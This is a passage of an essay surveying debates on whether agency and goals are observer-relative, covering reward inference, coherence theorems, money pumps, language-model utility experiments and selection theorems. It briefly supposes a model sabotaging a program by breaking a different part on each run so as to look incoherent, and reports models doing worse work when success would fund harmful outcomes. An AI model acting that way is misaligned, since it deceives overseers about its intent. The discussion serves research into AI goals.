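| To miss the cheese: +1 for missing it, −1 for getting it | Takes the worst action, except that a bell startles it into going left |

Most people would choose the explanation in the top row. But further trials can't provide evidence for it over the other three, because all four imply the same action in every situation.

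Simplicity doesn't favour it either. Let *K* stand for the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given any explanation that fits, a few extra instructions are enough to run the planner on the reward function and print the policy, so

*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is a small constant that covers the extra instructions. Given the policy, another few instructions turn it into the explanation by habit:

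*K*(habit, 0) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*.

Putting these together, the explanation by habit is at most 2*c* longer than any other explanation that fits, including the simplest one. The same goes for the mouse that wants to do exactly what it does. As for the mouse that wants to miss the cheese, its explanation is the ordinary one with two signs reversed, so the two have almost the same length. (The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. One could always design a language in which one's favourite explanation is the shortest.)

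The mouse's behavior still passes the test in *Real Patterns*, because a program that reproduces its policy over thousands of mazes will be much shorter if it refers to the side with the cheese. So there really is a pattern involving cheese, but we can't use compression to determine whether it belongs to what the mouse wants or to how it chooses. This weakens the earlier reply to Stich about the boy at the lemonade stand, which relied on every excuse making a description longer. The excuse "He always does the opposite of what he wants" adds very little length, and it lets us describe the boy as wanting to give the wrong change and nearly always failing.

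Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanations of human behavior we find sensible are longer than the silly ones. One experiment found that how much people would pay for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of human irrationality would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The choice of explanation doesn't affect our predictions about the mouse, but it matters a great deal if we want to help it, because someone who accepted the explanation in the bottom row would take the cheese away. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method for learning what people want needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

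This supports Abel and colleagues up to a point, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. But Armstrong and Mindermann write of a true reward function that the observer fails to find, and that failure doesn't show that the function doesn't exist. Their observer knows what the mouse would do in every situation but never looks inside its head. If the mouse's brain compared the two sides and picked the one it rated higher, that would be evidence against pure habit. It would be harder to use brain evidence to rule out the mouse that wants to miss the cheese, because "picks the higher of two ratings" and "picks the lower, with the signs reversed" can describe the same machinery, much as physicists could have called the electron's charge positive. We would need other evidence, such as whether the mouse seems distressed when it eats, to tell which sign is right.

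### A comparison with personal identity

Some writers on AI safety reach a similar conclusion by comparing agency to personal identity, as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit held that a person's identity over time consists of nothing more than facts about body, memory and character. "Same person" is a useful summary of those facts, but it can fail in unusual cases. By analogy, they argue, questions about agency are really questions about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. "Agent" summarises the answers well for people dealing with one another, but it may mislead us about AI systems. In particular, someone who thinks agents are a natural kind may come to assume that a real agent maximises utility and that people, animals and today's AI systems are imperfect versions of one.

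Critics have replied that, on a view that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category that is useful in science may count as a natural kind. By that standard, they argue, "agent" has as good a claim as many categories in biology. Others point out that evolution and reinforcement learning both make agency a natural concept, especially for animals that move around and sense and handle things. They accept that real animals act on learned and inherited habits rather than neatly maximising utility. That is a good reason to reject a narrow picture of agents, but not the broader category of things that pursue goals.

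The comparison with Parfit also gives less support to frame-dependence than it seems to. If agency consists of other facts about how a system makes decisions, those facts may be objective. The temperature of a gas, for example, summarizes how its molecules move and doesn't depend on the observer. The comparison does suggest that there may be borderline cases in which we know everything about how a system works and have nothing left to discover about whether it is an agent.

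### Systems that draw their own boundaries

Barandiaran and colleagues, who supplied most of the four conditions, would not accept how Abel and colleagues use them. They agree that an observer can divide the world in many ways. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. But they require an agent to draw its own boundary and set its own norms. A living cell builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and some conditions are good or bad for it because it falls apart without the right ones.

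By this standard, a bacterium that swims toward food is an agent. Gas in a container isn't, because the container sets its limits. A person with Parkinson's disease is an agent, but her tremors aren't actions, because no norm of hers governs them. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's needs, but the cat is the one acting.

They defend the requirement with a regress. If an agent existed only because an observer had drawn a boundary around it, that observer would need another observer to draw a boundary around him, and so on forever. This argument works against anyone who thinks boundaries exist only once somebody has drawn them, but Abel and colleagues need only say that many boundaries are possible and that any verdict about agency is relative to one of them. They could add that preferring the boundaries a system builds for itself is also a choice of frame, although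 there is a reason for that choice. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the related point that if any state an observer picks out can count as a system's goal, we can no longer distinguish the system's own norms from functions its users have imposed on it. In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, Winning (2019) takes the intermediate position that agents are real only relative to a perspective, but that the perspective need not be an outsider's.

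A more direct reply comes from Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system, so that it could no longer be objective. Velocity is a counterexample to that inference, but they also propose a condition that they think any agent must meet, and which anyone could test in the laboratory. They sort systems into three classes:

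- Class I systems have no memory and pass their input on, perhaps scaled up or down.
- Class II systems transform their input by a fixed rule, and may have an internal state that carries a memory of the past.
- Class III systems also change the rule itself as a result of what they have done.

For a Class III system, with input *I* and output *R* at time *t*, and leaving out random noise,

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

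Here *T* is the rule that turns input into output, and *G* is the rule by which *T* changes. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class and plotted its output against a regularly varying input. A thermostat produced two fixed values. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through it, kept retracing the same loop. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity produced a loop that gradually drifted, and anyone who repeats the simulation will see the same drift.

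But the classes depend on a choice of description. *G* never changes, so we can treat *T* as part of the device's memory. The drifting device then follows a single fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues classify the ordinary memristor this way. Its resistance changes with its history, but they count that as a change of state because the law governing it stays fixed. Abel and colleagues raised the same problem about adaptation. Thermostats are also hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. Unlike a real thermostat, the one they simulated switches on and off by a timer, whatever its input.

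### Does a necessary choice have to be arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues are probably right that we can't test for agency without making some choices first. But we also have to choose where Everest stops, and every sensible choice includes the summit.

Abel and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since their detailed claims are about "plausible" boundaries and "plausible" choices of variables. They wouldn't need that word if every frame were equally good. Their detailed claims are also weaker than their conclusion suggests. They claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers about the source of an action, and that for many systems the answer about adaptation varies with the frame. There may still be systems for which all plausible frames give the same answer.

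To find out whether there are any, we can ask what someone would have to accept in order to reverse the usual verdict.

| System | Usual verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone rolling downhill | Not an agent | Accepting a goal that adds nothing to what gravity already predicts |
| Broken thermostat | Not an agent | Counting an output that never varies as adaptation |
| Working thermostat | Disputed | Counting changes of output or only changes of rule; including the engineer or leaving her out |
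| Mouse that follows the cheese and gives up if it becomes inedible | Agent | Leaving the cheese out of the model |

We don't need to appeal to anyone's purposes to reject the frames that would reverse the verdict on the stone, the broken thermostat or the mouse. Attributing a goal to the stone adds nothing to our predictions, so it fails however much improvement we require. The broken thermostat's output never varies, so it can't be responding to anything. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, anyone can discover the omission by moving the cheese. A mouse that acts from habit isn't an exception if we define agency by behaviour, because a habit that tracked the cheese through every change to the maze would count as pursuing it. For the working thermostat, however, both ways of counting changes are sensible, and we can't choose between them by experiment.

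Many cases resemble the thermostat. A slime mould, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, can find the shortest path through a maze to food, and if someone cuts that path, it soon finds the next best. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how different fields interpret this. A control theorist sees minimal agency, a developmental biologist sees a clear case of goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist may see no agent at all, because the organism has no memory system and doesn't represent its goal. Hallgren denies that these choices are arbitrary, since each field needs its models for different problems. The verdict then depends on interests, which is a stronger dependence than needing to specify a frame. But part of the disagreement can be tested. The control theorist's model implies that the slime mould won't improve from one trial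 to the next, while the biologist expects it to cope with new kinds of disturbance. After those tests, the remaining dispute would mostly be about how to use the word "agent".

Abel and colleagues offer no formal proof and invite others to make the argument rigorous. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) do something close to this in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, for systems whose task is to keep things within acceptable limits. In their framework, an observer chooses the system's boundary, its goal, and how to interpret it as pursuing that goal. They prove that whenever a system succeeds at such a task, an observer can consistently credit it with beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates as it receives new information.

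Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. Each minute, a thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is 20 degrees or below and off if it is 21 or above. If the temperature starts between 19 and 22, it will stay in that range. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees while the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 while it is off. But the room soon settles into alternating between 20 and 21, so another observer, who considers only that cycle, can say the same thermostat knows the temperature exactly. Both accounts are consistent with everything that happens during the cycle.

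The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which succeeds at holding a door open. But if we describe the doorstop as having only one state, its "belief" can never change, whatever goal we give it, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues hold that the observer's choices are unavoidable but not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. They suggest we might remove the dependence on an observer by studying every possible boundary, goal and method at once. Such a study could yield results that hold for every choice of goal, such as the doorstop's unchanging belief, though that result may still depend on how we describe the doorstop's states.

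Jørgensen and colleagues limit how far agency can depend on the level of description. Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions that a critic will score highly and a critic that tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave as if they did. So a goal may appear only when we treat several agents as one. However, Jørgensen and colleagues require the coarser description to preserve the causal relationships in the finer one, and they prove that in their framework non-trivial agency can't emerge at the coarser level if there are no agents at the finer level.

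## The realist argument from coherence: money pumps and utility functions

Realists about agency can accept that any behaviour fits some goal and still deny that goals come from an observer's choice of frame. They argue that a system that pursues one thing today and undoes it tomorrow wastes time, money and energy, and that a more capable system should waste less. If a system can avoid such waste only by acting as if it were maximising a single utility function, then capable systems will end up with goals whether or not anyone observes them. The mathematics behind this argument comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

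### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30 per cent chance of cheese and a 70 per cent chance of nothing. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
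- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

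*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …,

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome. The choices fix these numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which we may pick freely, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Suppose a mouse satisfies the axioms and likes cheese best, then seeds, then nothing. We can set the utility of cheese at 1 and of nothing at 0. If the mouse is indifferent between seeds for certain and a 60 per cent chance of cheese (otherwise nothing), seeds have a utility of 0.6. An even chance of cheese or seeds then has an expected utility of 0.8, so the mouse will choose it over a 75 per cent chance of cheese, even if nobody has ever offered it that choice. From one measurement, we can predict how the mouse will choose between any gambles over these three outcomes.

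It doesn't follow that any real mouse satisfies the axioms, or that a mouse satisfying them calculates expected utilities. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) points out that the theorem contains nothing about waste or exploitation. Connecting it with waste requires a further argument that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off.

### Paying to go in circles

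The usual argument is the money pump. Suppose an AI agent that books flights prefers Alder Airlines to Birch, Birch to Cedar and Cedar to Alder, and will pay $5 for each improvement. It starts with a Cedar ticket and $200. It pays a broker $5 to exchange Cedar for Birch, another $5 to exchange Birch for Alder, and another $5 to exchange Alder for Cedar. Now it has the ticket it started with and $185. After 13 rounds it has the same ticket and $5, although in every trade it preferred the ticket it received to the one it gave up.

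No utility function over the three tickets fits these preferences, since Alder's number would have to be higher than Birch's, Birch's higher than Cedar's, and Cedar's higher than Alder's. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for all four axioms. If they work, anyone who violates an axiom can end up worse off by their own standards, even if they know in advance which trades are coming.

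Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the case for expecting goals in advanced AI from arguments like this one. At its strongest, the case is that a system whose choices work against one another gets less of whatever it cares about. Its developers will train such choices out, its competitors will exploit them, and a system able to examine its own behaviour may correct them itself. A system with none of these faults satisfies the axioms, so it maximises expected utility, and the utility function it maximises is its goal. Observers would then discover a very capable system's goals, as they discover its weight.

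The pressure toward coherence is real but limited. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, agrees that people shouldn't expect to find an inconsistency they can exploit in a much smarter system, because the system would have noticed it too. He adds that the system might leave an inconsistency alone if fixing it took more resources than it saved. The booking agent loses money only if someone offers it the right trades in the right order, which may never happen. The pressure also acts only on systems that already have preferences, so a stone can't be money-pumped. The argument is therefore about how a system's preferences will fit together if it has any, and we need another reason to expect it to have them.

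### A utility function for every behaviour

Shah's main objection is to the last step, from maximising a utility function to having a goal. He gives every system a utility function like that of the mouse that wants to do exactly what it does. For each history *h* of what the system has observed and done, and each action *a* it could take next, define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

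The booking agent's first 40 trades earn it 40 points by this measure. Any other sequence of 40 actions would include at least one that scores 0, so it would earn at most 39. The agent has therefore maximised utility even though it spent its whole budget trading in circles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is compatible with any behaviour.

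If so, knowing that a system is coherent doesn't help us predict what it will do. Shah argues only that we can't infer that an AI system has goals from the fact that it is intelligent. He accepts that people may build AI systems with goals.

Grace replies that behaviour is not necessarily coherent just because an observer can describe it that way. If the booking agent in fact cares about money and tickets, it is failing by its own standards, even though someone could invent other standards by which it succeeds. That seems right, but it assumes there is a fact about what the agent cares about, which is what the realist set out to prove.

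A more promising reply is to restrict what a utility function may depend on. If it can depend only on outcomes, such as where things end up or how much money is left, coherence rules out some behaviour. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which appears on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page, takes this approach. A small example shows how a theorem of this kind can rule out behaviour.

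Suppose a robot is in one of three rooms and has one move left. It can stay or go to either of the others, and only the room it ends up in matters. Its rule specifies a destination for each starting room, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. A rule is optimal only if every destination it uses is tied for best.

| Destinations the rule uses | Number of rules | What the robot must value |
|---|---|---|
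| One room | 3 | That room is at least as good as any other |
| Two rooms | 18 | Those two are tied for best |
| All three rooms | 6 | All three are equally good |

A robot that always moves one room clockwise follows one of the six rules in the bottom row, so it can be optimal only if it doesn't care where it ends up. If moving also uses battery charge that it values, it isn't optimal at all. Only three of the 27 rules fit a robot with a single favourite room.

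The restriction therefore gives coherence some content, but it isn't one of the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern leave open what counts as an outcome, and a dancer who cares about the steps and not about where she finishes isn't irrational. Some AI safety researchers defend the restriction by pointing out that developers often train AI systems by grading results, which would tend to remove any preference for going in circles. That claim about how people build AI is plausible, but if it is true, the system has goals because of its training, and the theorem explains only why those goals are consistent.

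### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to an earlier step, the claim that only expected-utility maximisers can avoid waste. He disputes the assumption that preferences must be complete. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But the extra dollar may well not change her mind, and then she has what he calls a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one item to the other nor regards them as equal. Her preferences are then incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

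In the money pump against her, she can take the egg and a dollar, or give up both for a choice between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so she may give them up. She also doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she may then take the egg, losing a dollar for nothing.

But her preferences don't force her to choose this way. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. So after passing up the egg and dollar, she takes the album. He shows that this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never requires her to act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can plan ahead. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

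A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong and wants a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of building exploitation arguments. The dispute is partly about words, since Thornley accepts the theorems people usually cite but denies that any of them derives expected-utility maximisation from the avoidance of waste. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

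His objection weakens realism about utility functions more than realism about goals. The woman with the egg still wants the egg, the album and the dollar, and she will go to some trouble to get each. We could describe her with several utility functions and say that she prefers one thing to another only when all of them rank the first higher. She is an agent by any ordinary standard, though someone who saw only her last choice might wrongly conclude that she preferred the album to the egg.

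### Why "as if" is not enough

If a system satisfies all four axioms for ordinary outcomes such as money and tickets, we can say that it chooses as if it were maximising a utility function. A ray of light passing from air into water behaves as if it were minimising its travel time, and physicists use this principle to predict its path, but nobody thinks the ray compares routes. Likewise, the theorem guarantees that a utility function fits the system's choices, but we can't infer from it what produced them.

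To conclude that the system really has the goal, a realist needs another premise. It could be that something inside the system represents possible outcomes, compares them and causes it to act on the comparison. We would have to examine a particular system to find out whether this is true of it. Alternatively, the realist could accept Dennett's view that having a goal is just being compactly and reliably predictable in terms of it. Shah's utility function then doesn't qualify as a goal, because it takes as long to write down as the policy does. An ordinary ranking can be much more compact. If a system chooses consistently among 500 outcomes, a list of 500 numbers is enough to reproduce its choices for all 124,750 possible pairs. This gives the realist a pattern that exists regardless of who observes it, though Dennett's view supports no stronger realism than that.

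### Do more capable models choose more coherently?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a pattern in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, swapping the order of the options. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

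P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ turns a difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

The models could have failed this test, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance. If a model had picked at random, about a quarter of the sets of three outcomes would have formed a cycle like the three airlines. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test also had fewer cycles, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which is some evidence for the realist's extra premise. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

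They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The rankings do seem to be real patterns, but a consistent ranking needn't be a goal. A program that scored sentences by how cheerful they sounded would never rank them in a cycle, but it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, to make a seven-step ladder for each outcome. They had models choose between every step and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model chooses an outcome over some alternative, it should choose a better version of that outcome at least as often. A model passed on a given ladder and alternative only if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell as the steps improved.

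| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Across 16 model configurations, the average was 59.5 per cent. Coherence didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0 per cent, slightly better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped most of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so confusion about which variants were better doesn't explain the failures.

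In this test, a single small dip counts as a failure even if the choices mostly moved in the right direction. A model that always chooses the same side, however good the variant, also passes. Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat, so some of its high score may reflect insensitivity to the variants. Still, the results count against the simple claim that larger models have more coherent values.

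Other experiments suggest that the order of a model's preferences is more stable than their strength. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different risks and returns. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, but moving an option within the menu could change the value they gave it. Adding a third investment that was worse in every respect could also change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make choices both without a writing task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

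Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A shift by a factor of 2.47 would turn that into roughly four to one or twenty-five to one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem depends on these magnitudes because they determine which gambles an agent accepts. If they change with the task, a model doesn't have one utility function over the outcomes. We could restore a single function by making it depend on the task as well, but each such addition moves us closer to Shah's function, which fits any behavior.

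The wording of a question can change even the order of a model's preferences. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced a voting problem described in two logically equivalent ways. They chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time under the first description and 68.8 per cent under the second.

A model's preferences may also have little influence on how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then told the models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from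 chance. The models had room to improve, since telling them directly to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time.

Equal performance doesn't prove that the preferences never affect behavior, since a surgeon may prefer some patients to others and operate equally well on all of them. The models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so consequences made some difference. But if we attribute a goal to a model based on its answers to forced choices, we shouldn't assume it will work harder to achieve that goal.

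### Systematic errors and a "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues approached coherence through mistakes. When a capable model does something its developers didn't want, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be acting inconsistently, with no stable goal behind the error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error into

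error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance measures how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose one thermostat aims for 20 degrees but always produces 23, while another with the same target produces 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first thermostat's error comes entirely from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0, while the second's comes entirely from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

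They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs of each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the trend isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

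Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistics, but an agent acting in the world often can't retry its actions.

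Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. That is evidence against the view that capable systems converge on perfect coherence, at least for these models, but it isn't evidence that they lack goals, since a chess player who loses in a different way every time is still trying to win. Varied errors can also be deliberate. A model trying to sabotage a program would score as incoherent if it broke a different part on each run.

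Their measure also depends on how well the training objective matches what the developers wanted. A model might learn its training objective almost perfectly and still fail consistently because the objective was wrong. Hägele and colleagues worry that such errors would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful mismatch, so we can't infer from their results how common it would be elsewhere.

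## The realist argument from selection: what evolution and training tend to build

Evolution and training both keep the systems that perform well and discard the rest. A realist can therefore ask what a system must contain to survive selection, and not only which utility functions fit its choices. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) turned this question into a research programme. A selection theorem is a result about which internal parts a system will tend to have, and how they will connect, if natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit has selected it across a broad class of environments.

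His follow-up, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, includes a case that shows how this differs from asking what is rational. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any fraction of her money at even odds on a coin that lands her way 60 per cent of the time. To maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything on every toss, but then she has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after ten tosses. If she instead maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, she will stake 20 per cent each time, and in the long run her money will almost certainly grow faster than under any other rule. This result, called the Kelly criterion, implies that after many years most of the money will belong to people who bet as if they cared about the logarithm of their wealth, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to care about it.

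### Bacteria and stock markets

Wentworth came to the subject through two puzzles, which he described in episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research. One of them is about how biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli*. They say that it gathers information, keeps a model of its surroundings and decides where to swim, but the models they write down contain only chemical reactions and feedback loops, and nobody knows how to derive a goal or a belief from those.

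If you drop a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria, they soon gather around it. Each cell is so small that its measurements of sugar are very noisy, so it has to track them over time. Sensor molecules on its surface detect sugar and change a chemical signal inside the cell that controls its swimming. If the concentration stays high, a second mechanism returns the signal to normal, so the signal depends on whether sugar is increasing, not on how much there is. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

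The other puzzle came from finance. Traders can't reliably extract free money from an ideal market, so by the coherence argument the market as a whole should have a utility function. Economists have shown that it generally doesn't. Suppose a market consists of Ann, who keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google, and Bob, who does the opposite. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If Ann and Bob are equally rich, a share of Apple and a share of Google have the same price. But if earlier trades have left Ann with five sixths of the wealth, two thirds of their combined wealth is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for two of Google. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, but it accepts different trades, so no utility function over those holdings can describe it.

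Wentworth concluded that the coherence theorems left out the fact that a system's internal state can affect what it will trade. Once that is included, he expects an unexploitable system to look like a committee whose members each have a utility function, although he has proved this only for choices that don't involve probabilities. The woman with the egg and the album also fits this description. So selection doesn't have to produce a system with a single goal, even here, where waste is penalized as heavily as anywhere.

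### A regulator that models nothing

Claims about internal models are older than claims about internal goals. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

In their setting, a regulator responds to a disturbance, such as the weather outside a house, and the two together determine an outcome, such as the temperature indoors. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured this by the entropy of the outcome,

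*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero when the same outcome *z* always occurs. Now suppose that on cold days the regulator picks at random between two responses that lead to different temperatures. It could lower the entropy by always picking the one that leads to the more common temperature, so the best regulators never randomise in this way. They may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same temperature, but that is needless complexity. Without it, the regulator has exactly one response to each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby called this rule a model of the weather.

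However, the rule may give the same response every time. The broken thermostat, which always sets the room to 20 degrees, is a perfect regulator by this definition, but its "model" contains nothing about the weather. A device that held the room at minus 40 would do just as well, because entropy doesn't depend on which temperature occurs. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth wrote that Conant and Ashby's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper.

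His repair makes the regulator's job harder by requiring it to store its observations in a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If two observations imply different probabilities for the state of the world, some task will require different responses to them, so the memory must distinguish them. Remembering any other difference between observations wastes space. The best memory therefore stores exactly the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign after making those observations. That deserves to be called a model, but only an optimal regulator with the smallest sufficient memory has to contain it.

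### Finding causes in a decision

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) obtained a result that also covers imperfect agents. They considered an agent that makes one decision. Its utility depends on that decision and on variables that influence one another, such as a disease and its symptoms. Somebody then interferes with these variables. The agent knows what the interference was but cannot practise under the new conditions, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain drug.

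Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes optimal decisions under every local intervention on each variable, and under every random mixture of these interventions, then its decisions are enough to recover the whole causal network behind its utility, including the probabilities. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a variable makes no difference to expected utility. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered network is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links.

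The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. For example, a gardener scores a point whenever she covers her seedlings before a frost or leaves them uncovered before a mild night. An experimenter tells her he will force a frost on a randomly chosen fraction *q* of nights and leave the others to nature. If the natural chance of frost is *p*, she should cover the seedlings when *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* is more than one half. If she starts covering them at *q* = 3/8, then *p* must be 1/5. The experimenter can repeat this on nights when he has also cleared away the clouds to learn how clouds affect frost without keeping any weather records.

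This is a demanding kind of competence. No doctor can cope with every possible interference with every relevant variable, although Richens and Everitt expect agents with narrower abilities to still know some of the causal structure. They also assume that the utility function is known from the start and that the agent's decision can't affect the variables, which rules out most of what we ordinarily call acting.

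### Which goal would the robot rather pursue?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Instead of interfering with the environment, they varied the goal. The David Abel among them is also the first author of the paper on frame-dependence. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
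- The agent observes the state completely and never acts at random.
- It accepts goals as instructions. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, whose number is called its depth, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Given these assumptions, an outsider can work out what the agent's actions do by seeing which goals it chooses. Suppose a lever in a robot's building releases a ball 30 per cent of the time. The outsider, who doesn't know this figure, tells the robot to pull the lever ten times and lets it choose whether to aim for at most *r* balls or more than *r*. The robot must indicate its choice with its first action.

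| *r* | Chance of at most *r* balls | Chance of more than *r* balls | Goal a competent robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
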